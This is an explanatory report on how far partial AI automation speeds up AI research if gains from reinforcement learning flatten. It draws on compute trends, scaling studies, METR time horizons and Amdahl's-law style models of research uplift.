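# Partly Automated AI Research After Reinforcement Learning Gains Slow

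## What is the scenario, and which speedups does it involve?

Partly automated AI research is AI development in which AI systems do some of the work and people do the rest. Leading AI companies already worked this way in 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes companies using their best models to build the next ones, often before the public had access to those best models. AI improved unusually fast that year, and a main source of the improvement was a training method, reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Several analysts expected the gains from this method to slow. The scenario concerns what happens to AI progress if they do, while AI can do only part of the research that might produce new gains.

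### Reinforcement learning and pretraining

A large language model first goes through pretraining, in which it repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more likely. This gives the model broad knowledge and the ability to imitate human writing fluently. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model receives a problem, such as a competition mathematics question or a bug in a program, and makes many attempts at it, each a long chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. A checking program grades the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to good grades more likely. People don't have to write out model solutions for this, but they do have to supply problems with answers that a machine can check, which are plentiful in mathematics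 and programming. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cautions that tasks whose correctness is harder to verify may not have seen the same acceleration.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the top score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. The link to reinforcement learning is plausible but not firmly established. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before those releases, and wrote only that it "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models.

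### The inputs to AI progress

Models become more capable through two broad factors, training compute and software progress. Training compute is the computing power a company uses to train the final model. Software progress is improvement in methods and data that yields more capability from the same training compute. A new method that needs only a third of the computing power to train an equally good model is worth as much as tripling the hardware. Researchers therefore often measure overall progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Reinforcement learning involves both factors, because the computing power it uses is training compute, and better problems and better ways of grading them are software progress.

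Research labor is one input to software progress. It is the thinking, coding and supervising that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Toner and colleagues split it roughly between research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results, and research engineers, who write the code, keep the experiments running and build datasets. AI systems can add to this labor directly. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for reinforcement learning, far more than one person could have built.

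The other input is experiment compute, the computing power that a company uses to test research ideas before a final training run. To find out whether a new training method is better, researchers train smaller models with and without it and compare them, which takes machines and time. The research organisation Forethought asked AI researchers what would hold back progress even with very capable AI assistance. Its paper *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that most of them named the running time of experiments. That is a good reason to count experiment compute separately from labor.

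Forecasting models use these same parts. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE both calculate total research input from the share of research tasks that AI has automated, experiment compute, and the computing power that runs the AI workers. They then convert that input into software efficiency and multiply that efficiency by training compute to get effective compute.

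### The two conditions

The scenario holds when reinforcement learning gains flatten and AI performs some research tasks but not all of them.

Flattening means that reinforcement learning adds markedly less capability per year than before. This can happen because its compute can no longer grow as fast, or because each increase in compute improves models less. Models would still improve through pretraining, larger training runs and new methods. The nonprofit METR measures models' time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Forecasters had in mind slowdowns like the one in the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, where one trend line has the growth of the time horizon falling back to half its recent rate by the end of 2026.

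In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described which research tasks their AI systems could do and which still needed people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the company's AI agents wrote, and a person had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, describes a similar division. It reports that the company's model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but remained far behind them in choosing what to aim for.

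In late 2026 the scenario remains conditional. AI does part of the research, but the capabilities that matter for that work are still advancing fast, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

If AI did no research, progress after reinforcement learning gains flattened would depend on how many people the laboratories employ and how much computing power they can buy. With full automation, no step in the research would wait for a person. Toner and colleagues describe two ways growing automation could play out if no tasks stayed with people for long. In an explosion, each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and a productivity boost that starts at perhaps 20 percent climbs to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. In a fizzle, AI takes over more and more of the work, but the research yields too little for a given input to keep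 the process compounding, and capabilities level off.

Partial automation can persist because some tasks are hard to automate, or because further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Anthropic lists a stalled trend and partly automated research as separate possible futures, and considers the stall unlikely. This scenario combines elements of both, because only one source of progress, reinforcement learning, slows while people and AI systems keep doing research together.

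### Four speedups

A claim that AI makes research "three times faster" can refer to faster coding, researcher uplift, faster software progress or faster overall progress. These quantities can differ widely, as a hypothetical laboratory illustrates. Each researcher spends four hours a day writing code and four on everything else, such as choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. The laboratory then adopts an AI tool that makes coding four times as fast and helps with nothing else.

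The scenario assumes a fourfold speedup in coding. Real companies more often report the volume of code, which also rises when people spend more of their day coding. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Researcher uplift is how many times faster a researcher would have to do everything without AI to match their useful output with it. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, calls this serial uplift to distinguish it from parallel uplift, which measures AI's usefulness as an equivalent increase in the number of researchers. A researcher in the invented laboratory can now finish the old eight-hour day's work in five hours, one for the code and four for the rest, which suggests a speedup of 1.6. By Amdahl's law,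 the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the total speedup. Even if coding took no time, the other four hours would remain, so the old day's work could go at most twice as fast.

But the researcher will not stop working after five hours. If she still codes for half the day, she produces four times as much code and the same amount of everything else. Without the tool, that output would have taken her sixteen hours of coding and four of other work, or twenty hours instead of eight, which gives a speedup of 2.5. This figure is too high, because she would never have bothered to write much of the extra code by hand. METR (2026) showed that the gain in value normally lies between these two measures, provided that people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI speeds up each task. In METR's example, where AI doubles the speed of coding and coding takes half the day, the gain is between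 33 and 50 percent.

Where the uplift falls in this range depends on how well extra code can substitute for extra work of other kinds. METR illustrates this with a simple measure of value, the square root of the product of the two amounts of work. By this measure, four times the code with the same amount of other work doubles the value, so the hypothetical researcher's uplift is 2.

Software progress speeds up by less than the researchers' work does, because the laboratory still has the same machines for its experiments. Researchers who work twice as fast have ideas ready to test twice as often, but then have to wait for machines. They can make up some of the difference by designing experiments more carefully and catching bugs before a run. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a rough rule, which Kwa quotes, for estimating the speedup in software progress. It multiplies the speedup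 of labor raised to the power 0.55 by the increase in experiment compute raised to the power 0.45. If experiment compute is unchanged, doubling the speed of labor speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.46. The powers are a judgment about how much each input matters, and other values are defensible.

Overall progress also depends on training compute. Suppose that before the tool arrived, the laboratory's training compute doubled twice a year and its better methods were worth another two doublings. Effective compute is the product of the two, so it doubled four times a year. With software progress 1.5 times as fast, methods now contribute three doublings a year, while training compute still contributes two. Effective compute therefore doubles five times a year instead of four, which makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast.

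The speedup factor fell from 4 to 2 to 1.5 to 1.25 because each step of the calculation added something the tool does not speed up: first the rest of the researcher's day, then the machines for experiments, then the growth of training compute. The factor would fall less if AI helped with those as well.

Kwa's figures for Anthropic fall in the same way from code volume to research speedup. Kwa started from the eightfold volume of code, assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and calculated a researcher uplift of about 2.8 and, by Greenblatt's rule, a research speedup of about 1.8. These are one person's estimates, and some colleagues at METR disagree with them. Kwa considered them consistent with Anthropic's statement of April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of "the overall pace of our AI progress". But the comparison probably needs another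 step, because the 1.8 accounts for research labor and experiment compute and is therefore a speedup of software progress, while Anthropic's wording reads more naturally as overall progress. If software supplied half of overall progress, as in the invented laboratory, the overall speedup would be 1.4.

In this scenario, a modest speedup means that AI's help brings overall progress to about 1.1 to 2 times its earlier pace, with everything else unchanged. What used to be a year of progress takes about eleven months at 1.1 and six months at 2. Even a doubling is modest compared with the tenfold and hundredfold speedups of an intelligence explosion. Estimates for 2026 fall near both ends of this range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*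 (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which put progress at roughly twice the previous pace from all causes together. If gains from reinforcement learning flatten, the pace that the speedup multiplies would fall, so a laboratory could have a speedup of 1.25 from AI and still advance more slowly than it did in 2025.

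## Why might reinforcement learning gains flatten, and have they?

Gains from reinforcement learning could flatten because its compute grows more slowly or because each increase in compute yields a smaller gain. The slowdown in compute growth is mostly a matter of arithmetic, and it had almost certainly happened by late 2026. The evidence on whether each increase now yields less is mixed, and it comes largely from models far smaller than the leading ones. AI progress as a whole had not visibly slowed by November 2026, but that doesn't show how much of it still came from reinforcement learning.

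### Catching up with total training compute

OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier. Epoch AI took that figure to refer to reinforcement learning alone. Developers could afford increases this large because they had started by spending very little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough to get huge gains.

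In May 2025 Epoch AI explained why the compute used for reinforcement learning couldn't keep growing tenfold every three to five months. That pace was possible while reinforcement learning was a small part of the total compute of the largest training runs, which was growing about fourfold a year. Once it made up most of the total, it could grow only as fast as the total did.

How long reinforcement learning takes to catch up with the total depends on where it starts. Suppose it grows tenfold every four months, which is three factors of ten a year, while the total grows fourfold a year, which is 0.6 factors of ten. Reinforcement learning then gains 2.4 factors of ten on the total each year. If it starts at 1 percent of the total, or two factors of ten behind, it catches up in ten months.

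The leading American laboratories did not disclose their starting shares, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its model R1 for outsiders to estimate one. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, or about 20 percent of the computation used to pretrain the underlying model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower share, 3.75 percent, for the related model R1-Zero. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ operations, and R1's reinforcement learning used only about 0.6 percent of that. The table gives the months needed to catch up from each of these starting points.

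| Starting share of the total | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3.75% | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.6% | 8 | 11 | 15 |

The highest starting share is more than thirty times the lowest, yet at any one growth rate the dates are within a year of each other. So Epoch AI could expect reinforcement learning to catch up by about 2026 without knowing any leading laboratory's true figure. The early pace can't have continued, however. Suppose a laboratory had started from R1's level in January 2025 and multiplied its reinforcement learning compute by ten every four months. By November 2026 it would have needed more than a hundred times the compute of an entire frontier training run, even with those runs growing fourfold a year.

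After the catch-up, growth in reinforcement learning compute falls from three tenfold increases a year to 0.6, a fifth of the earlier rate. Early charts from OpenAI and DeepSeek showed scores rising by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. If that pattern holds, the yearly gain from extra reinforcement learning compute falls to a fifth as well. Better methods could offset some of that decline, and Epoch AI acknowledged that innovations in data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models. Growth could also stall earlier if laboratories run short of suitable training problems.

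There is only scattered evidence of when individual companies began using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In July 2025, xAI's launch video for its model Grok 4 included a chart in which the two used about the same amount. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, judged in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, the coding company Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model. The post extends this to frontier laboratories in general, but one coding model is weak evidence for that. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reported that Scale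 AI, a supplier of training data to several large developers, now worked mostly on reinforcement learning. This is evidence of what kind of data its customers were buying, but not much evidence of how they used their compute.

Reinforcement learning may reach budget limits sooner than its operation count suggests. Much of its running time goes to generating attempts, which uses less of a chip's capacity than pretraining does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning gets 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak performance, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a reinforcement learning operation costs twice as much as a pretraining operation, so reinforcement learning takes half of the training budget when it performs only a third of the operations.

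### What an increase in compute buys

Ord argued that each increase in compute improves a model surprisingly little, which makes slower growth in compute matter more. His explanation starts with how rarely the model gets feedback during reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on its prediction of every token, which is a word or part of a word. With 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, learning which one came next provides at most about 16 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The real figure is nearer 3 bits, because a model well into its training can already predict much of the text. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets feedback on whether its final answer was right, and that feedback provides at most one bit.

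Ord made this case in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), which estimates the information gained per token for two kinds of task. R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem, which gives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guessed at a million tokens of output, which gives less than one bit per million. By these estimates, pretraining offers roughly 30,000 times as much information per token in the first case and 3 million times as much in the second. The grade carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success probability of p, it carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 0.47 at a success rate of 10 percent and 0.08 at 99 percent. Training a good model to be highly reliable is therefore especially slow.

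Ord qualified this argument. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and how much it does learn depends on how well the training method uses the signal. Graders can give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or fail. Some bits are also more valuable than others, since knowing whether a program works is worth more than knowing the exact wording of an internet comment. The success of reasoning models since 2024 suggests that these qualifications matter a great deal. The information argument is a reason to expect poor returns, but measuring how poor they are requires actual scores.

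Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on the mathematics competition AIME. Letting the model think a hundred times as long raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The gain from reinforcement learning was roughly half as large, so Ord concluded that a climb from 20 to 80 percent takes a hundredfold increase in thinking or a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later curve for o3 fits this reasonably well, rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. These figures are read from charts, and rounding affects the estimate considerably. At exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase, the climb would take about 4,300 times the compute.

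The comparison with pretraining is even rougher. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times more pretraining compute than the one before. Earlier studies equated such a step with a thousandfold increase in the compute used for thinking. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, the same gain would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

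On Ord's curve, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds as many points as the last, but it raises total training compute by a larger factor. When reinforcement learning used 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. When the two are equal, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold rise. Ord expected laboratories to manage another tenfold or hundredfold increase beyond GPT-5 and then to run out of cheap increases.

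### Can answers become training data?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, gives two reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. The figure rests on a few points from charts with the numbers removed, and OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while the amounts were small. A better training recipe can also change how much scores improve with each tenfold increase in compute. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their own recipe improved scores more than twice as much per tenfold increase as a common alternative, though with much less compute than OpenAI used for o1 or o3.

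The reply also disputes how long reasoning will keep requiring so much compute. When a model reaches a good answer through a long chain of reasoning, its developer can save the chain and train another model to imitate it, without repeating the search. Imitation also gives the model something to learn from at every token, which avoids much of the information problem. Epoch AI examined two models trained this way in 2025. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Their own reinforcement learning then took less than 1 percent and less than 0.01 percent of their pretraining compute, respectively. Both scored well, and Nvidia's model was comparable to R1 and o1.

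But both companies were catching up with models that already existed. To produce new capabilities this way, a model must first find answers that earlier ones couldn't, and someone must be able to tell that those answers are good. Epoch AI's evidence is mostly about the cost of reaching a known level. Scoring about 27 percent on the mathematics test FrontierMath took about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, and the cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI added that models trained by imitation tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. The reply weakens the claim that users will keep paying heavily for longer thinking, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can keep producing new capabilities at its old pace.

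Analysts also disagree about how much of the early gain came from training. Ord credited most of it to longer thinking, which reinforcement learning had made useful. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute, with a plausible range from no gain to the equivalent of a hundred times the compute. It attributed about half of that gain to reinforcement learning and half to longer thinking. Both analyses drew on nearly the same pair of Anthropic models, so the disagreement is partly about how to attribute the gain. Either way, a laboratory whose gains from reinforcement learning have flattened can still get better answers by having its models think longer, but this takes more compute every time a model is used.

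### Do the curves bend?

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public study of how scores respond to reinforcement learning compute, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Scores followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

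Here C is compute, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 processor-hours, and the curve closely predicted the second half.

The ceiling differed between methods. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Letting the model reason for up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to higher final performance. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Many other popular adjustments only changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. So a single run can flatten while the field keeps advancing, as long as researchers keep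 finding better training methods and base models. Whether the field's gains flatten therefore depends partly on software progress, which AI assistance might speed up.

A pass rate also can't exceed 100 percent, so it has to level off. An S-curve on a fixed set of problems is weak evidence that capability has stopped growing, because a laboratory can move on to harder problems.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a curve without a ceiling of this kind. Their study, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, trained 63 models on over 50,000 mathematics problems. The models came from the Qwen2.5 family and ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The error rate L, meaning the share of test problems a model fails, fell with compute C as a power law:

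log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level and k(N) measures how efficiently a model of that size learns. If k were 0.1, every tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the remaining errors. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues described this with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N), where K_max is the limit k approaches as models grow and N₀ is the size at which k reaches half that limit. The benefit of model size therefore levels off, but for a model of a given size, the fitted line keeps falling as compute grows. The same form fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The experiments also eased one worry about data, since models could train on the same problems up to 25 times without clear harm, although 100 times was too many.

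Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute can be almost impossible to tell apart over a limited range. This can explain how one study finds a ceiling and another a steady decline in errors. They trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps and fitted both curves, which matched the scores about equally well. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, but a run on mathematics and code levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

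Cheng and colleagues also found that after reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model used fewer different strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. In 12.7 percent of its responses, it used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Their theory treats training mainly as a shift towards strategies the model could already produce. If that is right, gains flatten once the model nearly always picks a strategy that works, and further gains have to come from somewhere else, such as better pretraining. But not all the experiments support this explanation. On a planning task that the base model almost never solved, training raised the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent.

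None of these academic runs comes near the compute of a leading laboratory in 2026. The longest took 100,000 processor-hours, about as many as DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, but on newer chips. The closest thing to recent evidence from a large company is Meta's April 2026 report on its Muse Spark model, which Cheng and colleagues cite for scores that rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps. Those scores were measured during training, so they don't show how much the gains carried over to other work.

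Reinforcement learning may bring the smallest gains in skills it doesn't train directly. Ord suspected that the scarcity of information would limit breadth, so that models would improve greatly at the skills laboratories chose to train and little at others. In the study by Tan and colleagues, training on mathematics improved performance on unseen mathematics problems but barely helped with code or science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found more transfer in some cases and losses in others, depending on the base model and the training data. Transfer matters more for research automation than the exact shape of the performance curve in mathematics, because much of the work still left to people has no quick automatic check.

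### Did progress slow in 2026?

The forecasts can be compared with METR's time horizons, which METR estimated in March 2025 were doubling about every seven months. In a January 2026 revision with more and longer tasks, METR (2026) found the same doubling time as with the earlier tasks, 196 days, for the whole period since 2019. For models since 2023 it found 131 days, compared with 165 using the earlier tasks, and for models since 2024 it found 89 days, compared with 109. Both versions show an acceleration, but the recent doubling times depend substantially on the choice of tasks. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that METR rated at eight hours or more.

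*METR Time Horizons*, the forum post mentioned earlier, predicted in early 2026 that this pace would end in 2026 or 2027. Much as Epoch AI did, it argued that reinforcement learning would soon take a sizable share of compute spending and could then no longer grow so quickly. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would still leave models with time horizons about ten times as long as on the older trend. One commenter thought the slowdown was already visible in the length of task that models completed 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard. That length had risen quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to its earlier slope. This was an informal reading of a few noisy points, but it is the sort of pattern one would expect if reinforcement learning had stopped speeding up.

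Progress on the main measure, time horizon, did not slow with the next models. In January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The uncertainty range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the newest models could do nearly all the tasks in the test.

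Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks for METR's November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Growth would also be exponential if the doubling time had returned to seven months, so this doesn't refute the forecast. The update also found that models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

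*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with the length of real tasks that models completed at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. That growth comparison covers only four months at one company, and everyday work differs from METR's tasks in many ways. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the time horizon as a direct measure of how useful models are for research.

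Even a perfectly measured time-horizon trend would not show whether gains from reinforcement learning were slowing, because the trend combines gains from several sources. Suppose the time horizon doubles three times a year, and reinforcement learning accounts for two of those doublings. If its contribution fell to half a doubling while that of other sources rose from one to two and a half, the time horizon would still double three times a year.

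Several other sources of progress were growing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out any reasoning. That length was doubling about every 373 days, with a wide interval of 167 to 691 days, and Epoch AI considers a similar trend unlikely to come from reinforcement learning. Models could also think for longer, and AI was helping with research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

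Growth in reinforcement learning compute must have slowed, but better problems, graders and recipes could have kept its contribution high. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, still credited reinforcement learning with major capability gains. To measure its contribution, a laboratory would have to train the same base model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, hold its thinking time fixed, and test it on work unlike the training problems. OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 show results at different amounts of training compute, roughly as this test would require, but only for a single mathematics competition.

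## How much do the tasks left to people limit the speedup?

If gains from reinforcement learning flatten, progress depends more on new methods, and people still do part of the research that produces them. Amdahl's law gives the simplest estimate of how much their part holds back the whole. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time without AI. AI then speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone. The unchanged work still takes 1 − p, and the faster work takes p/s. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new time:

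S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s shrinks to nothing and S approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That work goes 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If AI already makes half of the work ten times as fast, making that half another ten times faster raises the total speedup only from 1.8 to 2.0. Extending the original tenfold speedup from 50 to 80 percent of the work instead raises the total to 3.6. A laboratory whose AI already codes very quickly therefore gains more from AI that can do other kinds of work than from AI that codes even faster.

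The share p refers to working time before AI arrived. Work that once filled half the day and now goes ten times as fast fills only 9 percent of it, so estimating p from current timesheets would understate how much of the job AI helps with.

### What the law leaves out

Applied to research, Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same amounts of coding, planning and checking, however easy one of them becomes. It also assumes that people can move to the work that remains. Suppose a laboratory has 50 people who write code and 50 who choose experiments and interpret results, and AI takes over all the coding. If the coders can't do the other work, the laboratory completes no more projects than before, because the other 50 people were already fully occupied. If all the coders can switch, twice as many people do the remaining work and output doubles, which is the most Amdahl's law allows.

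At least one company is changing its hiring in this direction. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before, and that its hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation skills. But hiring changes a workforce slowly, and good research judgment may be scarcer than coding skill, so the assumption that people can switch freely is probably optimistic.

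The fixed recipe, on the other hand, is too pessimistic. A researcher with cheap code can build a quick prototype instead of spending a week arguing about a design, or write a program that flags strange results instead of reading thousands of them. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one kind of work replaces another in this way. At zero the recipe is fixed. Between zero and one the tasks are complements, so extra code helps somewhat but can't make up for a serious shortage of everything else. Kwa gives a formula that allows for this, here in the same symbols as Amdahl's law:

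S = [p · s^(σ − 1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ − 1))

The formula assumes that people divide their time to get the most research done. Setting σ to zero reduces it to Amdahl's law. For any σ below one, the term with s approaches zero as s grows, so the speedup approaches a ceiling of (1 − p)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the same ceiling for a whole laboratory. The paper is mainly about when AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, but the ceiling holds whether or not that happens. With a as the share of research tasks that AI can do, the most research a fixed staff can produce, compared with working alone, is

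(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The speedup reaches this limit only when AI labor is so abundant that the automated tasks no longer slow research. Everyone then works on the human-only tasks. If those are half of the total, each gets twice as much human labor as before. With σ at zero, the laboratory's research doubles. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the plentiful output of the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarce output of the human-only ones. The exponent is then 1/0.39, or about 2.56, so research increases by a factor of 2 to the power 2.56, or about 5.9.

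| Share of work that AI does or speeds up | 10 times as fast, σ = 0 | 10 times as fast, σ = 0.61 | Ceiling, σ = 0 | Ceiling, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.2 | 5 | 62 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10 | 370 |

The ceilings differ far more than the speedups from tenfold help. Even with a ceiling as high as 62, a laboratory whose AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times as fast gets a speedup of only about 5. The middle columns are more useful for modest speedups.

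The ceiling is also hard to approach because AI labor is limited. Tadepalli shows that a laboratory's research can never exceed the sum of its human labor and its AI labor, measured as an equivalent number of researchers. When half the tasks are human-only and σ is 0.61, AI labor equal to the human staff doubles research. By Tadepalli's formula, AI labor worth ten times the staff multiplies research by 4.3, and a hundred times the staff by 5.5, still short of the ceiling of 5.9. If AI labor is small relative to the share of tasks it could cover, people go back to doing some of the automated tasks themselves.

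Nobody has measured σ well for AI research. Tadepalli took 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation. Models of this kind usually use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates of how capital replaces labor across the economy. Tadepalli's own range is 0 to 0.83. If half the tasks are human-only, that range gives a ceiling anywhere from 2 to 59. The model also omits experiment compute, so even a correct ceiling would apply only to research labor and would overstate the gain in software progress.

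### What eight times the code implies

Merged code per person at Anthropic had grown eightfold, which can be used to test the assumption that research always needs code and other work in the same proportions. If that assumption held and researchers used to spend half their time coding, no AI coding tool could more than double their output of anything, including code. An eightfold increase would be impossible. So either the extra code partly replaces other work, or much of it has little value. Kwa's July 2026 note works through both possibilities.

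The note starts with a Cobb-Douglas function, the case where σ is one. Call the increase in code M and the share of time that people spent coding before AI β. If AI helps with nothing else, the uplift U is

U = M^β

With M at 8 and β at one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8, which is the uplift mentioned earlier. Kwa's results for other values of σ show that this uplift hardly depends on σ, unlike Tadepalli's ceiling, which depends on it heavily.

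| σ between code and other work | Coding speedup needed to explain the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Kwa starts from the amount of code people produced and infers how fast they must have produced it. If code replaces other work easily (a high σ), people will have shifted most of their day to coding, and a speedup of less than five is enough to explain eight times the code. If code is a poor replacement (a low σ), people will have shifted time from coding to whatever is holding them up. They could then have written eight times as much only if AI made coding enormously faster, which frees plenty of time for the rest of the job. A high σ makes a given speedup more valuable but implies that the speedup was smaller, and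 the two effects almost cancel.

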